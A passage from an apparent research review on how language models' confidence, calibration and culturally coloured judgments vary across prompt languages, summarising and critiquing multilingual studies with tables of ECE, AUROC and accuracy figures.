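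*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) uses a different kind of test, based on the words "this" and "that". In its scenes, the reader faces another person across a table with three plates of fruit. If the other person says "Eat this plate", the reader must work out which fruit is left. Among Chinese speakers, 86% of answers took "this plate" to mean the one near the person speaking, compared with 62.5% among English speakers. Most of the other English speakers' answers took it to mean the plate near the reader.

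Wang and colleagues conclude that the five models they tested show no cultural differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results support this, since its answers in the two languages differed by at most 6 percentage points in the four comparisons they highlight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results do not, because when the other person said "this plate", it answered from the speaker's point of view 62% of the time in English and never in Chinese. That difference is large, but it runs in the opposite direction from the one in people. All the models also often answered that every plate was left, which almost no person did, so they may have handled the task too poorly for the results to reveal much about culture.

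If a prompt's language works by evoking a culture, telling a model in English to adopt that culture should have a similar effect. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared the two methods on 600 questions about problems with family, friends, partners and colleagues, using eight models and 12 languages besides English. With Korean, for instance, the model either received the question and answered it in Korean, or received it in English and answered in English as a native Korean speaker. A separate task made the model choose between confronting the problem directly, withdrawing, and redirecting, for example by seeking a compromise.

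With the original English questions, the models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time. The rate fell to 28.8% when they worked in the other language and to 32.3% when they only played a native speaker, so the persona produced about a third of the change that the language did. Luther and Brown had found the reverse for cultural values: a Chinese identity moved answers more than Chinese prompts did. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), naming a country in the prompt brought the answers of GPT-4 and its successors closer to the values of that country's people for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. "Native speaker" may be a weaker cue to a culture than a country's name, particularly for a language spoken in many countries, such as Spanish.

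Won and Hu didn't compare the advice with what real speakers would say, so it is unclear whether either method reflects the speakers' cultures. The fall in confrontation is an average over languages as different as Dutch, Persian and Japanese, and might come from switching away from English or from translating the questions. When Won and Hu kept only the closest translations, the direction of the difference between the two methods stayed the same in all 12 languages. That makes poor translation a less likely explanation for the difference, but it doesn't show that culture explains it.

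### Words of certainty and doubt

None of these tests measures confidence. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou come closer in part of their research, which examines how models word their answers. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and asked the models to include an expression of certainty or doubt. Native or advanced speakers rated GPT-4o's expressions as weak, moderate or strong, and the researchers trained classifiers on these ratings to label the Llama answers.

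GPT-4o's wording varied greatly between languages. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weakeners, compared with about 4% in English. Strengtheners made up 80% of its expressions in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. When it used a strengthener, it was wrong 18% of the time in Mandarin and 11% in English. At first sight, the Mandarin results resemble the finding that Chinese participants were more overconfident than Americans.

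However, most of the difference in errors follows from the model's accuracy. The table shows error rates for two of the models, both across all questions and when they used a strengthener.

| | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 19.0% | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o, strong wording | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% | 18% |
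| Llama 3.1 70B, all questions | 33.3% | 42.5% | 65.5% | 54.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong wording | 35.6% | 42.8% | 66.4% | 53.1% | – |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong about 7 percentage points more often in Mandarin than in English, but its answers overall were wrong 5 points more often. The remaining 2 points don't require a cultural explanation either, because a model that uses strong wording for 80% of its answers can't reserve it for its best ones as easily as a model that uses it for 42%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the error rate for strongly worded answers was almost the same as the overall error rate in each of the four languages with figures for both, including English, so its strong wording indicated almost nothing about whether an answer was right.

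Accuracy alone can't explain the share of strong and weak wording. GPT-4o was about as accurate in Japanese as in Mandarin, yet it hedged in Japanese and sounded certain in Mandarin. Rathi and colleagues point out that this matches how people talk. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty.

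Japanese makes it possible to tell whether models have absorbed people's overconfidence or their habits of speech. Yates and colleagues found no reliable difference in overconfidence between Japanese and American students when both gave percentages, so a model that had absorbed people's overconfidence should sound about as sure in Japanese as in English. A model that had absorbed habits of speech should hedge much more in Japanese, as GPT-4o did. The Mandarin result fits either explanation, so on its own it is weak evidence that a model has taken on Chinese overconfidence.

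Even the size of the differences in wording is uncertain. The prompts contained ten sample answers, five certain and five doubtful, with phrases that speakers of each language had suggested, so the models were imitating different phrases in each language. The raters also categorized similar phrases differently across languages. They counted the equivalent of "I think it is" as moderate in French and German but weak in Japanese, which adds to the number of Japanese weakeners. Agreement among raters was only 0.26 in Mandarin, compared with 0.45 in English, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreements in Mandarin were about whether an expression was moderate or strong.

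GPT-4o also often failed to include an expression as instructed. It used one in 77% of its Japanese answers, but only 29% of its English answers and 23% of its Mandarin ones, and Rathi and colleagues excluded the answers without one. Strengtheners therefore appeared in about 19% of all its Mandarin answers and 12% of its English ones, a much smaller gap than among the answers with an expression, where the figures were 80% and 42%. The researchers also collected the Mandarin answers in February 2025, five months after the others.

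A better test would have the model give a percentage along with its verbal expression of confidence. If GPT-4o wrote "I think" in Japanese and "I am certain" in Mandarin but put its confidence at 80% both times, the difference would be stylistic. If the percentages also differed but accuracy didn't, the language would have changed the model's stated confidence.

### Numbers that change with the language

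Jia and colleagues found larger changes in numerical answers than Sun and Wang did. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 about a friend who has no energy and finds it hard to concentrate. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely the model would be to recommend a therapist. Whatever its language, the prompt placed the friends in either China or the United States and told the model to answer as someone with that background would. The researchers ran each of the four combinations of language and country 100 times per model.

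| | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, how depressed | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o, chance of recommending a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, how depressed | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chance of recommending a therapist | 70.0 | 46.1 |

Both models were more likely to recommend a therapist in English, in line with the more positive attitudes that bilinguals showed in English. But GPT-4o's response to the stated country is harder to explain by culture. If English raised its answers by bringing in American attitudes, placing the friends in the United States should have raised them too, but this had no reliable effect on the recommendation and slightly lowered the rating of depression. DeepSeek's results fit the cultural explanation better. Its chance of recommending a therapist was 13 points higher for the United States than for China, although English still raised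 it by 17 points when the country was the United States and 31 when it was China.

DeepSeek rated the depression at exactly 40 in all 200 Chinese runs, whichever country the prompt named. Jia and colleagues couldn't explain this. The 40 looks more like the model's default number in Chinese than a judgment that reflects Chinese attitudes, because such a judgment would presumably change when the friends lived in America. A default like this would also make a model's probabilities differ between languages even if it weighed the evidence the same way in each.

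These numbers aren't clear cases of judgment bias, because there is no right answer to compare them with. A lower chance of recommending a therapist could be reasonable if therapy is harder to find or carries more stigma. The experiment also used only one short message, so its results can depend heavily on how one or two words translate, even though two bilingual speakers checked the translation.

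*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* reports an audit in which seven models rated humans and AI on qualities such as creativity and productivity, in English and Chinese. In English the models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive than AI, and in Chinese they rated the two almost equally. But the Chinese term emphasised consideration for others more than sensitivity to their emotions, so the models may have been judging a different quality. Ratings of intrinsic worth also favoured humans less in Chinese, by 0.19 points, but a translation check had found the wording for that quality equivalent.

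## The view that the gaps reflect how well a model knows a language

Models learn from far more English text than Tamil or Yoruba text, and they answer fewer questions correctly in languages they have seen less of. A third view is that a model's confidence is less reliable in some languages because the model knows them less well, regardless of their speakers' culture. If so, calibration should be worst in the languages with the least training text. Two models' calibration should also differ in the same language if one of them knows it better.

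Terranova and colleagues cite early evidence from Krause and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 was overconfident across languages. Later comparisons cover many more languages and models.

### Calibration in more than a hundred languages

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, on two sets of human-translated multiple-choice questions. MMMLU has exam questions in 15 languages, and Belebele, the reading test that Du and colleagues also used, covers 122 languages and varieties. They included eight examples in the question's language in each prompt and used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. These are the results on MMMLU, where "other" is the average of the 14 languages besides English.

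| | ECE, English | ECE, other | AUROC, English | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phi | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

All eight models were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones outside English, and seven were also worse calibrated. The exception, Olmo 3, was poorly calibrated in English too.

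The two Qwen models suggest that training on more text in more languages helps with calibration. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages, and Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 119. The gap in ECE between English and the other languages fell from 0.055 to 0.016. But the gap in AUROC didn't shrink (0.081 and 0.089), so the broader training may have made the model's overall level of confidence more accurate without narrowing the gap in how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

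Zhou and colleagues also compared Llama 3's results on Belebele with each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Languages with more pages had higher AUROCs (a rank correlation of 0.66) and lower Brier scores (−0.59). The Brier score, which Yates and colleagues used for people, measures squared error. It is weaker evidence about calibration than the AUROC is about ranking, because it also depends on accuracy. Its outcome-variance term is 0.09 when a model gets 90% of answers right and 0.24 when it gets 60% right, so the score can worsen in a low-resource language even if calibration doesn't.

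The ECE is also a poor guide on its own. On MMMLU, Llama 3 was better calibrated in Yoruba than in any other language except English, with an ECE of 0.08. Yet it answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely better than chance, and its AUROC was 0.58. Its confidence was low enough to match its accuracy but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its average ECE was almost the same for low-resource languages (0.230) as for high-resource ones (0.217), but its average AUROC was clearly lower for low-resource languages (0.61, compared with 0.67).

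Llama 3's worst ECE was 0.42, in Chinese, a high-resource language. It got 23% of the Chinese questions right, slightly below chance, while Aya got 52%. This looks more like a problem with the answer format than poor knowledge of Chinese. Llama 3's ECE and Brier score are also inconsistent under the usual definitions. An average confidence error of 42 points adds at least 0.18 to the Brier score. Answers that are right 23% of the time, with confidence that doesn't separate right from wrong, add about the same again. The total should be roughly 0.35, but the published score is 0.20. The Arabic scores have a similar mismatch, so it is safer to rely on Llama 3's AUROC than its ECE.

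A model that is less proficient in a language isn't always more overconfident in it. Across the languages of MMMLU, Aya averaged 76.9% confidence and 48.8% accuracy, while Llama 3 averaged 36.0% confidence and 43.2% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe Llama 3 as well calibrated in English and underconfident in other languages. The size of a gap may depend on the model's proficiency in the language, but its direction also depends on how developers trained the model.

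### General questions and local ones

For the general part of *MlingConf*, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 translate English questions on trivia, maths, common sense and science into Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. They discarded questions whose versions differed in meaning, which removed 762 of 2,000 trivia questions but only one of 1,319 maths problems. This suggests that translation preserves meaning much better in some subjects than in others.

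Averaged over three ways of measuring confidence, Llama 3.1's ECE was 0.23 in English and French, 0.34 in Chinese and Japanese, and 0.35 in Thai. Its AUROC varied much less, from 0.64 in French to 0.68 in Japanese. The similar ECEs in Chinese and Japanese fit this view better than the cultural one, because Chinese participants were more overconfident than Japanese ones in the studies by Yates and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because ECE measures overconfidence and underconfidence together.

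The models didn't always do best in English. On maths problems, Llama 3.1's stated confidence was worse calibrated in English than in any other language, with an ECE of 0.50, compared with 0.35 in Thai. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 also solved slightly more of the problems in Chinese than in English. Xue and colleagues suspect that the models saw many Chinese maths problems in training.

On questions about a particular country, both accuracy and confidence estimates were best in that country's language. Xue and colleagues therefore identified the place each question concerned and asked the question in the matching language, which worked better than using any one language throughout. English seems to have an advantage on general questions because the models learned more of the relevant facts from English text, and it loses that advantage when the facts appear mostly in another language.

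Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of newer models from five families, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 general-knowledge questions in each of seven languages and wrote the prompts in the same language as the questions. English had the best average on every measure. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was reliably lower than those of German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, but not reliably lower than that of French.

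The results for ranking were less consistent. English had a reliably higher AUROC than French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, but not than German or Hindi. The researchers describe all seven languages as high-resource, so the amount of training text might explain little of the variation among them.

### How harder questions can produce the same gaps

Questions are harder for a model in a language it knows less well, so the hard-easy effect alone could make its calibration worse in Tamil than in English, even if it judged its own knowledge equally well in both.

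Zhou and colleagues' results for MGSM, a set of maths word problems, show how much of the gaps accuracy alone can explain. Llama 3 wrote out its reasoning in eight languages. The researchers measured its confidence by how much more probable each token was than the next most likely one, averaged over the answer. In the table, the ECE is in percentage points, and the last row is the sum of the ECE and accuracy.

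| | English | German | Spanish | Russian | Japanese | French | Thai | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 18.0 |
| ECE | 18.0 | 26.2 | 26.7 | 30.3 | 36.9 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 66.0 |
| Sum | 82.0 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 84.0 |

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the last row gives its average confidence. On that assumption, Llama 3's average confidence stayed between 81% and 84% while its accuracy fell from 64% in English to 18% in Bengali, so its ECE differed between languages by almost exactly as much as its accuracy did. French, a high-resource language, had the same accuracy as Thai and almost the same ECE.

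This measure of confidence may be unusually insensitive to difficulty. Terranova and colleagues argue that token probabilities in free text track an answer's fluency more than its truth. A model could write wrong solutions in Bengali as fluently as right ones in English.

A preregistered study by Michael and colleagues provides broader evidence that difficulty affects confidence. They asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, how confident they were in their answers to questions in English. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where their accuracy was 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

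These tests differ in more than difficulty, and the researchers decided to compare them in this way only after the fact. They therefore built another test, LifeEval, in which the task stays the same. The model learns a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the correct probability. For a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$ years, it is

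$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. A narrower margin makes success less likely, and the model can see this from the question.

With a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose too little as the margin widened, so they were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one.

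Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rose as the best achievable chance of success fell. A slope of 1 means roughly that a model ignored difficulty, and a slope of 0 means it fully adjusted for it. The slope averaged 0.73 for six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It was almost 1 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1.

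Suppose a model's accuracy is 30 points lower in another language, and this affects its confidence the way a harder LifeEval question would. A slope of 0.73 would add about 22 points of overconfidence, and a slope of 0.17 would add about 5. Reasoning models might therefore have smaller gaps between languages. But this comparison could underestimate their gaps, because LifeEval questions state the margin, whereas nothing in a Bengali question indicates that the model's Bengali is weak.

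A model's confidence can change for reasons other than difficulty. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o and found them less sensitive to difficulty than people are. When told to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, the models changed their confidence in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same. A prompt's language could affect confidence in a similar way, so a difference in confidence between two languages doesn't prove that the model knows one better than the other.

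### African languages and English at equal difficulty

Grimbly tried to control for difficulty when comparing languages. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions, which professionals translated from English into 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Zulu. Seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered every question four times, with the options in a different order each time so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. The instructions stayed in English, so only the language of the question and its options changed.

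Accuracy was 69% in English and 35% in the African languages, and the AUROC of token-probability confidence was 0.82 and 0.60 respectively. Confidence was therefore a less reliable guide to which answers to check in the African languages. Grimbly estimates that a model held to its English error rate could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions.

Lower accuracy doesn't by itself cause the AUROC gap. Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages, and the gap stayed at about 0.22. The definition of AUROC implies this result, since removing right answers at random doesn't change the typical confidence of right or wrong answers.

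The next step was to choose English questions by difficulty. Grimbly scored each one by how often 5,226 other models had got it wrong, then compared the languages in several ways:

| English questions used | African minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.216 | −0.233 to −0.198 |
| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | +0.015 | −0.039 to +0.056 |
| The same hard questions in both languages | −0.046 | −0.101 to −0.001 |
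| All, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 | −0.048 to +0.057 |
| All, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.209 to −0.172 |

The gap nearly vanishes when the English set is limited to its hardest questions. Models rank their answers to these questions badly in English too, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth.

Across all the questions, the expected calibration error was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English, but it was 0.09 lower in the African languages than on the hardest English questions. The models gave confident wrong answers to many of those hardest questions, which is an example of the hard-easy effect in English.

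To compare the languages at equal English difficulty, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups, from easiest to hardest in English, calculated the AUROC for each language within each group, and averaged the differences. Most of the gap remained. Grimbly repeated this with a second difficulty score, based on the errors of the other models in the study, and with different weights for the ten groups. Between 54% and 91% of the original gap remained.

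An invented example shows how a gap can vanish when only hard questions are left. Suppose a model answers 100 easy English questions with 90% confidence and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones with 50% confidence and gets 35 right. Its AUROC over all 200 questions is 0.83, because it is more confident on the easy questions, which it usually gets right, than on the hard ones, which it usually gets wrong. If the easy questions are removed, every remaining answer has the same confidence and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

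The result therefore depends on whether the comparison matches accuracy or difficulty in English. On AfriMMLU, confidence mostly ranks African-language answers no worse than it ranks English answers that are wrong equally often. But among questions that are equally hard in English, confidence ranks the answers worse when the questions are in an African language.

Neither result separates weaker confidence from differences in why the questions are hard. The English questions that remain after the first adjustment are hard because few models know the answers, while many of the African-language questions would be easy for the same model in English. A model can be equally accurate on both sets for these different reasons, so the same AUROC doesn't prove that its confidence works equally well in both languages.

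The second adjustment makes the questions equally hard only in English. In the four easiest groups, accuracy was still 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages. The AUROC gap was also largest where the accuracy gap was largest (correlation 0.86). On a line fitted to these results, the AUROC gap is near zero where accuracy is equal.

That is only weak evidence for difficulty as the explanation, because the two accuracies were close only on questions where both were near chance. On such questions, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly in any language, so they can't be used to tell whether it works worse in some languages than in others. A better test would use questions that a model answers with equal accuracy in both languages, well above chance.

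Other results fit the view that the gaps arise at least partly from how well the models know the languages. Machine-translating the African-language questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and the AUROC by 0.06. With difficulty in English held equal, translation closed about a quarter of the remaining gap. The raw gap was also about half as large for elementary maths, where most of the answer options are numbers and less of the text is in the African language.

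Larger models had larger gaps between languages. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. As accuracy in English rose, the models' confidence also became better at separating correct English answers from incorrect ones, and the African languages fell further behind. The gap can therefore widen as models improve, even if they don't get worse in any language.

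### Language after controlling for accuracy

Terranova and colleagues dealt with the same problem through regression, a statistical method for estimating several influences at once. They predicted each calibration score from the language, the model and the method of measuring confidence, then added accuracy to see whether language still mattered:

$$\text{ECE}=\beta\times\text{accuracy}+\text{language}+\text{model}+\text{method}$$

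Accuracy explained a further 13% of the variation in ECE, with lower ECE where accuracy was higher. Language remained a reliable predictor, and a result this strong would occur by chance alone only about 3 times in 10 million. This appears to contradict the idea that the gaps are due only to difficulty.

The remaining effect of language depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. It was especially clear when models used words to express their confidence without seeing examples first. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, accuracy explained more of the variation than it did with the other methods.

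Terranova and colleagues converted the models' phrases into numbers using native speakers' ratings, which differed between languages. If a model uses the equivalent of "probably" in the same situations in Italian and Japanese, but Italians take it to express more confidence, the model's measured calibration will differ between the two languages even if it is equally sure in both. Part of the effect of language could therefore come from wording and how people interpret it.

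The regression also fits a straight line to the relationship between accuracy and ECE. The hard-easy effect suggests a V shape, because overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones both raise the ECE. A straight line would miss this shape, so some of the leftover error could appear as an effect of language.

The remaining effect of language on the AUROC was weaker, which roughly agrees with Grimbly's finding that the ranking gap almost disappears at equal accuracy. But Terranova and colleagues found no reliable link between accuracy and the AUROC, while Grimbly found a strong one. One likely reason is that the seven high-resource languages in Terranova's study differ much less in accuracy than English and the African languages do.

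Du and colleagues compared much stronger models across high- and low-resource languages. They tested 25 "decision models", which developers have fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a decision, such as whether a message is harmful or which tool a program should use. In English, the models were 87% to 91% accurate, and on questions that also had versions in other languages, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 0.4 points. This table shows the changes from English, in percentage points, for some of the 13 other languages. The last column shows how much more overconfident the models became.

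| | Accuracy | Confidence | Added overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| Russian | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.3 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 |

Overconfidence rose most in the languages where accuracy fell most, as this view predicts. The increase in Chinese was about the same as in Russian, where accuracy fell by a similar amount, and less than half the increase in Thai. The cultural view would suggest a large increase in Chinese, because Chinese participants in human studies were overconfident.

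The clearest evidence comes from comparing different models in the same language. The eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil and became 5.3 points more overconfident. Models built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0 points and became only 1.5 points more overconfident. Tamil culture can't explain this difference, because the language and the questions were the same. Qwen3.8 was already weak in Tamil before the fine-tuning, when it lost 21.4 points and Gemma 4 lost 3.9.

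These results show that overconfidence grows as accuracy falls, but they don't show that a model is worse at judging its own reliability in Tamil. The AUROC fell from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil on the same questions, but Grimbly's objection that translated questions are not equally hard for the model applies here. The fall could be due to difficulty, a weaker confidence signal or both.

How well a model knows a language doesn't fully explain the gaps either. Differences among models built on the same base made up 3% of the total variation in how much accuracy they lost, but 22% of the variation in how much more overconfident they became. Two models that know a language about equally well can therefore differ in how well their confidence adjusts to it, presumably because developers fine-tuned them differently.

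The kind of task also matters. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points outside English, so the models became no more overconfident. On questions that test knowledge of school and university subjects, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3, so overconfidence grew. Translation also affects the result. Overconfidence rose by 1.9 points on items that people had translated or written, but did not rise on those that Du and colleagues had translated with a language model. The machine-translated items came from different tasks and languages, but overconfidence was also lower on the machine versions when identical items were compared.

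### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Many users see only the confidence a model states, and in some tests outside English, this is less reliable than token probabilities. On AfriMMLU, Grimbly found that the two were equally well calibrated in English, both with an ECE of 0.23. In the African languages, the ECE was 0.43 for token probabilities and 0.56 for stated percentages. Stated percentages were also worse at separating correct from incorrect answers in the African languages (AUROC 0.54) than in English (0.71).

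Part of the difference could arise because asking for a percentage changes the answer. The models chose the same option under both prompts for only 73% of the African-language questions. But where the answers agreed, the ECE of stated percentages was still 0.11 higher. The difference ranged from almost nothing for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The gap also varied by test. On AfriXNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, the ECE of stated percentages was only 0.01 higher in the African languages, and it was slightly lower on the questions where both prompts led to the same answer.

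Xue and colleagues found the opposite pattern for Llama 3.1. The ECE of its stated confidence was 0.17 higher than that of its token probabilities in English, but only 0.02 higher in Thai. The gap was larger in English mainly because the model's token probabilities were much better calibrated in English (0.15) than in Thai (0.36). GPT-3.5's stated confidence was, on average, better calibrated than its token probabilities in all five languages.

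Zhou and colleagues' tests of written answers show why the type of question matters. These are Llama 3's ECEs for stated confidence and for one measure based on token probabilities, the average probability of the tokens in the answer:

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, token probabilities | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Factual questions, stated confidence | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Maths problems, token probabilities | 0.19 | 0.43 |
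| Maths problems, stated confidence | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities on factual questions and better on maths problems, both in English and in other languages. Both measures were worse outside English on both kinds of question. On AfriMMLU, moving from English to another language had added more error to stated confidence than to token probabilities, but it didn't on these questions.

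Terranova and colleagues found reliable performance differences between languages in only 10 of 84 pairwise comparisons for stated percentages, compared with 46 for token probabilities. The comparisons covered four measures, including accuracy. Results for stated percentages also varied more, which makes real differences harder to detect, so the lower count doesn't mean that stated percentages are fairer to speakers of different languages.

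Grimbly suggests a cleaner test of stated confidence, in which the model's answer is fixed first and the model is then asked how likely it is to be right. The stated percentage and the token probability would then refer to the same answer, and comparing them across languages could show whether stating confidence is itself harder for a model in a language it knows less well.

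## How a bias trained in one language reaches others

Zhou and colleagues describe Llama 3's post-training as mostly English. If that training makes the model more confident or leads it to give higher probabilities, the change may or may not appear when someone uses the model in Hindi or Yoruba. Finding out requires testing the same model before and after post-training, in several languages. OptimismBench compares base models with chat models and compares languages, but not both at once.

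### Base and chat models in English

Cho and Koshiyama gave the 60 scenarios to eleven base models and their chat versions, in English only.

| | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
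| Llama 3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2-2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs, by as much as 40.9 points. It rose even more in the Gemma pair and hardly changed in the Mistral one.

Cho and Koshiyama's results support the claim that each developer's post-training moves Skew in its own direction, which is weaker than their conclusion that post-training sets the sign of the bias. Skew kept its sign in five of the eleven models, and it ended further from zero than it began in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Cho and Koshiyama also calculate a 1 in 32 probability that Skew would fall in all five Qwen models if the direction were random, but this treats the models as independent. If their developer trained them in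 much the same way, they are closer to one observation than to five.

Some base models often didn't follow the reply format. Only 58% to 63% of replies from the two larger Llama base models were readable, and only 11% of those from Mistral's base model. At least 91% of replies from the other base models were readable, so unreadable replies can't explain the largest changes.

A model can also follow the format without weighing the evidence. The smallest Llama base model's Skew of −33.7 means its answers averaged 33% across questions about both success and failure. Its chat version averaged 54%. Post-training may have changed which numbers the model tends to write rather than how optimistic its judgments are.

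The chat models scored similarly in six languages, which is consistent with the change transferring between languages. But there are no base-model scores outside English, so Skew may already have been high in Chinese or Russian before post-training.

### Instruction tuning in 42 languages

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, compared models in many languages before and after tuning. They tuned each of three base models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on three different sets of instructions and answers, then measured the probabilities the models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. The questions came from GlobalMMLU, which has four options per question and covers 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options and covers 29.

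The table shows GlobalMMLU results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning on Alpaca, a set of English instructions. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the four answer options. It is 2 when each option gets 25% and 0 when one gets 100%, so lower entropy means more confidence.

| | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Entropy, before | Entropy, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
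|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.3% | 61.1% | 1.26 | 0.76 | 0.020 | 0.135 |
| German | 51.5% | 52.0% | 1.44 | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.161 |
| Arabic | 45.3% | 44.7% | 1.60 | 1.09 | 0.025 | 0.194 |
| Hindi | 43.3% | 43.0% | 1.70 | 1.20 | 0.019 | 0.145 |
| Bengali | 37.5% | 38.4% | 1.69 | 1.25 | 0.027 | 0.199 |
| Hausa | 34.7% | 35.5% | 1.76 | 1.39 | 0.037 | 0.167 |
| Amharic | 29.2% | 30.5% | 1.78 | 1.50 | 0.055 | 0.124 |

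Accuracy barely changed, but the model became more confident and worse calibrated in all of these languages. The ECE rose more than in English in all of them except Amharic. This is strong evidence that training in one language can change confidence in others.

Entropy fell by about 0.5 in English, German, Arabic and Hindi, but by only 0.37 in Hausa and 0.28 in Amharic. The smaller drops may mean that the bias transferred only partly to languages the model knows less well, or they may reflect the languages' different starting points. If tuning magnified the differences between options by the same factor in every language, entropy would fall least where the options began nearly equal, as they did in Amharic.

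A model can know a language poorly and still be fairly well calibrated in it, which bears on the view that gaps reflect how well a model knows a language. The base model's accuracy ranged from 60% in English to 29% in Amharic, but its ECE never exceeded 0.055 in these languages. Before tuning, its confidence mostly fell along with its accuracy.

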